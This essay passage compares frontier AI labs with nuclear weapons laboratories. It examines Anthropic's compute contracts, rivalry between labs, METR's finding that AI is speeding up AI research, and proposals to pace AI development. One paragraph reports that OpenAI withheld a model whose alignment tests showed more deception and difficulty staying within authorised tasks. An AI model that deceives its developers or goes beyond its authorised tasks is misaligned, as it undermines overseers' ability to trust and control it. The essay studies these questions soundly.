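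Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, looked at seven infrastructure contracts in the original filing, worth $630 billion in total. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion (70%) of that, even if it does not use the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum payments to the largest suppliers as $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic makes these payments only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays payment.

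The agreement with SpaceX is much less binding, because either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at SpaceX's Colossus data centres until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, but at any given time it is committed to paying less than $4 billion.

Some suppliers have further reasons to want growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that notes from the chip designer Broadcom finance $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of being paid in cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the same companies are among Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and lenders.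 A decision to stop growing would therefore disappoint all of them.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less than the company has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic once only expected to grow, but it acknowledges in the filing that it must now "expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments it has signed.

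This is technological momentum in Hughes's sense, and the filings document it unusually well. But the contracts can't explain how scaling began, because Anthropic signed them when scaling was already well under way. They also require the company to pay for compute, but not to train larger models with it. Anthropic could use more of the capacity to answer customers' questions, or perhaps pass some of it on to others. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, used Colossus 1 for its own AI work, then agreed to rent the entire site to Anthropic, a direct rival. German chemical engineers similarly looked for new uses for their high-pressure plant. Being able to redirect compute makes it easier for one lab to slow down, but the chips stay in use.

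Staff are harder to pass on. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to leading researchers and offered them enormous pay, according to Epoch AI. He also promised that the new lab would have "industry-leading levels of compute". If researchers choose employers partly by how many chips they can use, a lab that stops buying chips risks losing its researchers.

### Which came first, the plans or the national strategies?

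In Zuckerman's account, the laboratory proposes a weapon and the military need comes afterwards. AI only partly fits this order. OpenAI's founders were betting on scale in 2015, by Altman's account, before China's government published its national plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the scaling law did not appear until January 2020, so a government could want supremacy in AI before any lab had published a scaling law to justify it.

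A country can, however, want to lead in AI without wanting giant data centres. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race for dominance and promised faster permits for building data centres. By then, OpenAI had tripled its power capacity in a single year. The labs had committed to scaling at least five years before the plan, which now helps to justify that commitment.

Zuckerman's argument predicts this order, but almost any successful invention would follow it, since somebody usually has to show that a thing works before a government wants more of it. To show that the labs defined the need themselves, we would want evidence that officials adopted a goal, or came to see a threat, because the labs had suggested it.

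Fisher and Severini describe one episode that comes close. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the heads of several frontier labs signed. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed new international measures and said that the alarm was "loudest from the developers who designed it". Fisher and Severini think politicians defer to such experts partly because regulation needs the companies' cooperation and partly because outsiders understand the technology poorly. Zuckerman's ministers were in much the same position, since they couldn't check the technical case put to them. But the weapons designers he had in mind warned about the other side's weapons, whereas the AI developers in 2023 were warning about their own product.

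Warning about a technology can still start a race to build it. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), compares today's warnings with the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Leo Szilard, the physicist who wrote most of it, told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and urged him to speed up research. The Manhattan Project eventually followed, although Germany never mounted a sustained effort of its own. The comparison is weak support for Zuckerman, because the physicists in 1939 had no weapons laboratory to keep in business, but it does show how fear of a technology can become a reason to build it first. Establishing whether the labs' warnings had that effect on American policy would require evidence of what officials read and believed, not just a list of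 dates. The evidence for this mechanism is much weaker than the evidence for the other two.

### The case that scaling simply works

A lab might still buy more chips without faith in scale, long contracts or allies in government, because scaling has produced results and customers are paying for them. AlexNet won an open contest against other methods. The scaling law could have failed anywhere in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but it held throughout. Businesses that are free to leave have bought so much that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. Epoch AI reports that tight supply raised the hourly price of an AI chip by about 30% in 2026. Although investors may be betting on a prediction about AI, companies that pay by usage are mostly buying help with their code or accounts.

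This explanation accounts well for the direction of growth but not for its speed. The formula provides no reason to quadruple compute each year when returns diminish so steeply. MacKenzie suggests two motives for continuing to scale. Many people think AI is a "winner takes all" business, in which even a slightly better model brings disproportionate rewards. Others hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI. In both cases, the labs are acting on beliefs about the future that current sales can't confirm.

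Labs can also improve models in other ways. MacKenzie reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alarmed financial markets in early 2025 with a successful model that had needed far fewer resources. Lonneke van der Plas, who works on Maltese, a language with about half a million native speakers, told him that a model trained on everything turns out much worse than one trained on carefully chosen text, because much of the Maltese online is bad machine translation. Lu would answer that efficiency keeps scaling affordable, since cheaper computation lets a lab move further along the same curve. That is a good answer to the DeepSeek example but a poor one to van der Plas's, where adding more text made the model worse.

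The explanations will be easier to tell apart when growth becomes harder. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute triples each year. If two labs together start with a fifth of it and quadruple their own compute each year, they will use about 80% within five years. To keep up that pace afterwards, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI doubts that this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. A lab that had scaled only because scaling worked could then buy less compute. Anthropic could also buy less, but it would still owe its suppliers for capacity it had reserved years earlier.

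## Where frontier labs differ from weapons laboratories, and what has slowed each

A weapons laboratory's only customer is its government, so the designers can't offer a warhead to anyone else if the government stops paying for it. A frontier lab has many customers, shareholders and lenders, and none of them can stop it alone. People also use its models every day, whereas nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Frontier labs have also begun to use their models in the research that produces the next ones.

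### Customers and investors instead of a ministry

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the company's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

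Customers therefore covered about 97% of the quarter's operating costs. If they decided that new models were no better than old ones, Anthropic's revenue would suffer within months, while a defense ministry can keep buying an unnecessary missile for years.

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Falling share prices make new capital more expensive, which should restrain labs that depend on it, but they don't cancel contracts the labs have already signed.

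Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for compute. The obvious remedy is to reserve more compute further ahead, so even a loss can become a reason to expand. On this evidence, markets have mostly encouraged scaling, although they could also end it abruptly. Zuckerman wanted politicians to take charge of the technical men, which they could do because they controlled the laboratories' budget. Politicians don't have that control over a company funded by its customers.

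### Models in daily use

Weapons designers had to learn from tests, which were less informative than an outsider might expect. The designers whom MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed for a study included in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive yield "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured figure. They could not put instruments where they most wanted measurements, because doing so would have stopped the bomb from working.

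AI companies find out much sooner than weapons laboratories do whether what they've built is worth having. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. OpenAI told developers in 2025 that its cheaper GPT-4.1 was as good or better for many purposes. So a lab will drop a larger model when the improvement isn't worth the price.

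As with Honeywell's gyroscope, the buyers' judgement overrode the engineers' measure of progress. But AI companies get this judgement quickly, and from millions of users. This difference weakens the analogy for single models. It matters less for scaling as a whole, since OpenAI gave up one model and kept buying compute.

### Rivalry without momentum

Fear of losing customers to a competitor's better model might keep a lab scaling even if nobody inside it cared about scale. Momentum would keep a lab scaling for a while even without rivals, but nobody has been able to test this by removing the rivals.

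Weapons laboratories had competitors too. Livermore's first test, in 1953, failed to destroy even the tower holding the bomb. The staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but photographers from Los Alamos, the rival laboratory, got there first. Both laboratories, though, worked for the same government, which could have stopped them together. No single government has that authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese labs.

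Rivalry between states adds to the pressure. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes American technology companies, their financiers and government agencies as a single "tech-industrial complex" that the current administration considers critical to military dominance. China is also putting vast resources into AI, partly for military purposes. This looks like an action-reaction pattern, which needs little pressure from the designers, as in Evangelista's Soviet cases.

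Rivalry probably explains most of the speed of scaling, because even a lab that doubts the returns has reason to keep up. It explains the direction less well, because competitors still have to agree on what counts as being ahead, and they could have competed on price or reliability. Even if the labs agreed to stop competing, Anthropic would still be bound by its contracts.

### AI that helps to build AI

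METR, which evaluates AI models, sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

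The main public evidence for acceleration is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

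METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. So models can improve faster without faster scaling of the kind that Kaplan and colleagues measured.

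Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each contributes half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and in her simple model the two matter equally:

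rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The match is suggestive, but it depends on a rough model and on people's impressions of their own work.

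Secrecy is the most serious limit on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't judge that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

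In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. A lab's safety policy now formally takes expected progress into account, much as the design of a supercomputer once did.

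Weapons work had only a faint counterpart to this. During the Manhattan Project, a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, calculated how a bomb's core would implode. Each had a mechanical calculator and did one operation, such as adding or cubing. By the 1980s, designers had programs of up to a million lines and the fastest computers in the world, which their laboratories had encouraged manufacturers to build. That was a feedback loop of a kind, but warheads were not tools for designing new warheads. The design work depended on experienced people. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and a new one took five years to become useful.

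METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Even so, a lab that can get more research labour by running more chips has escaped a limit that no weapons laboratory could, and this is the difference on which the history of weapons is least useful as a guide.

### How the United States stopped testing

Congress voted for a testing moratorium in September 1992, fourteen years after the laboratory directors lobbied President Carter against a test ban, and American testing stopped that month. The Soviet Union had last tested two years earlier and had since dissolved.

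The number of warheads fell steeply in the same period. Figures the National Nuclear Security Administration released in 2024 put the American stockpile at 31,255 in 1967, 22,217 in 1989 and 3,748 in September 2023. The earlier decline came while the superpowers were still building more accurate missiles, so the total is a poor measure of how intensely they were competing. The later decline is harder to explain if the laboratories drove the race by themselves. In a 1997 essay for the London Review of Books, MacKenzie argued that many of the weapons no longer had a purpose, because Western armies didn't need them to stop a Soviet invasion and precise conventional weapons could destroy many of the other targets.

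The laboratories turned from testing to maintaining old warheads, using computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, observes that a weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding it, training recruits and winning over politicians. The new mission gave them reasons to continue. The laboratories kept their momentum after losing testing, their most important activity, though they no longer produced a steady series of new warheads.

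Some designers distrusted the simulations. During an earlier testing moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, confidence in the computer programs grew as older staff left. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people began "to lose touch with reality". After testing resumed, a test showed that designers had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on tritium, a radioactive gas that makes modern warheads more powerful.

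### Can a skill disappear?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a long enough halt could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people learn by doing and can't fully write down. One designer tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and gave up. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet scientists a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb, but they still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took. Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed and searched the literature thoroughly, but had no bomb by 1991.

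Countries that followed the United States, however, seem to have succeeded with their first tests, which would be surprising if the craft were so hard to recover. The American designers also had a motive for stressing that their judgement was irreplaceable, since many of them opposed a test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted both points and added that a future programme would know from the start that a bomb was possible, could draw on skills from the nuclear power industry and might settle for a crude weapon. They make a good case that losing the craft would delay a new programme, but a weak one that the ability to build a bomb would disappear. The United States has since started work on a new warhead, the W93, although it plans to base the nuclear components on designs it has already tested.

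Much less of the argument carries over to AI. Modern warheads use tritium, half of which decays in just over twelve years, so a hidden arsenal slowly deteriorates. A model's weights (its parameters) don't decay, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without knowing how to train one. The code and the published methods would also remain after a halt.

Frontier labs could lose the judgement needed to train the next model, such as knowing which small experiment will still work at a thousand times the scale. Anthropic's redactions suggest that labs have valuable unpublished knowledge, but secret knowledge isn't necessarily tacit, and an employee could write much of it down. MacKenzie wrote in 1997 that tacit knowledge "dies with its possessor" unless someone passes it on in person. If AI models learn to do the research, some of that knowledge will be stored in files that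 anyone can copy.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought controlling plutonium and enriched uranium was essential, because a bomb is impossible without them. Advanced chips resemble those materials more closely than AI researchers resemble weapons designers. If a halt left the chips running, a lab would still have most of what it needs to start again.

### Attempts to slow AI

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, who said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The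 company showed that it could withhold a model it had already paid to develop, but the delay was short and its research continued.

Some insiders wanted much more than this. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from over 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

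The proposed wait targets the feedback that METR tried to measure. It would be harder to police than a test ban, because seismographs in another country can detect most underground explosions, while METR could see Anthropic's research only with Anthropic's permission.

Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks has a point about compulsory assessments, which a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford more easily than a start-up can. The objection is weaker against a power to block training, because the largest labs would be the most likely to face it.

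In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it and had passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to regulating speed, because the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's central estimate is right and the pace holds, Anthropic would make about as much progress in that time as it would have made in three years at the old rate.

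### Insiders who ask for restraint

The letter and Amodei's proposals suggest that people inside frontier labs don't simply push for the next model. This may not set them apart from weapons scientists, who also sometimes argued for limits, although Zuckerman's technicians never asked anyone to restrain them. Oppenheimer's committee advised against the hydrogen bomb, and Agnew wanted locks on warheads. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 current and retired staff to discuss its future. One suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. The record shows no dissent. The speaker may have been serious or may have been arguing for more tests.

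The other interpretation is that the labs would like to slow down but can't do it alone. This fits the proposals better. The employees asked for an international effort, and Amodei asked for a law that would also bind his competitors. Both want restraint that applies to everyone, as people do when they fear being overtaken. This interpretation also fits Anthropic's finances, since a company with huge bills could withstand a wait of two or three months much more easily than a general pause.

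Both interpretations can be true, because a researcher can sincerely want a slower pace while the company's contracts and competitors create pressure to go faster. An employee's signature is weaker evidence about a lab than what the lab gives up. OpenAI gave up a little with GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei's waiting period would be a better test, since any lab could adopt it before Congress acts.
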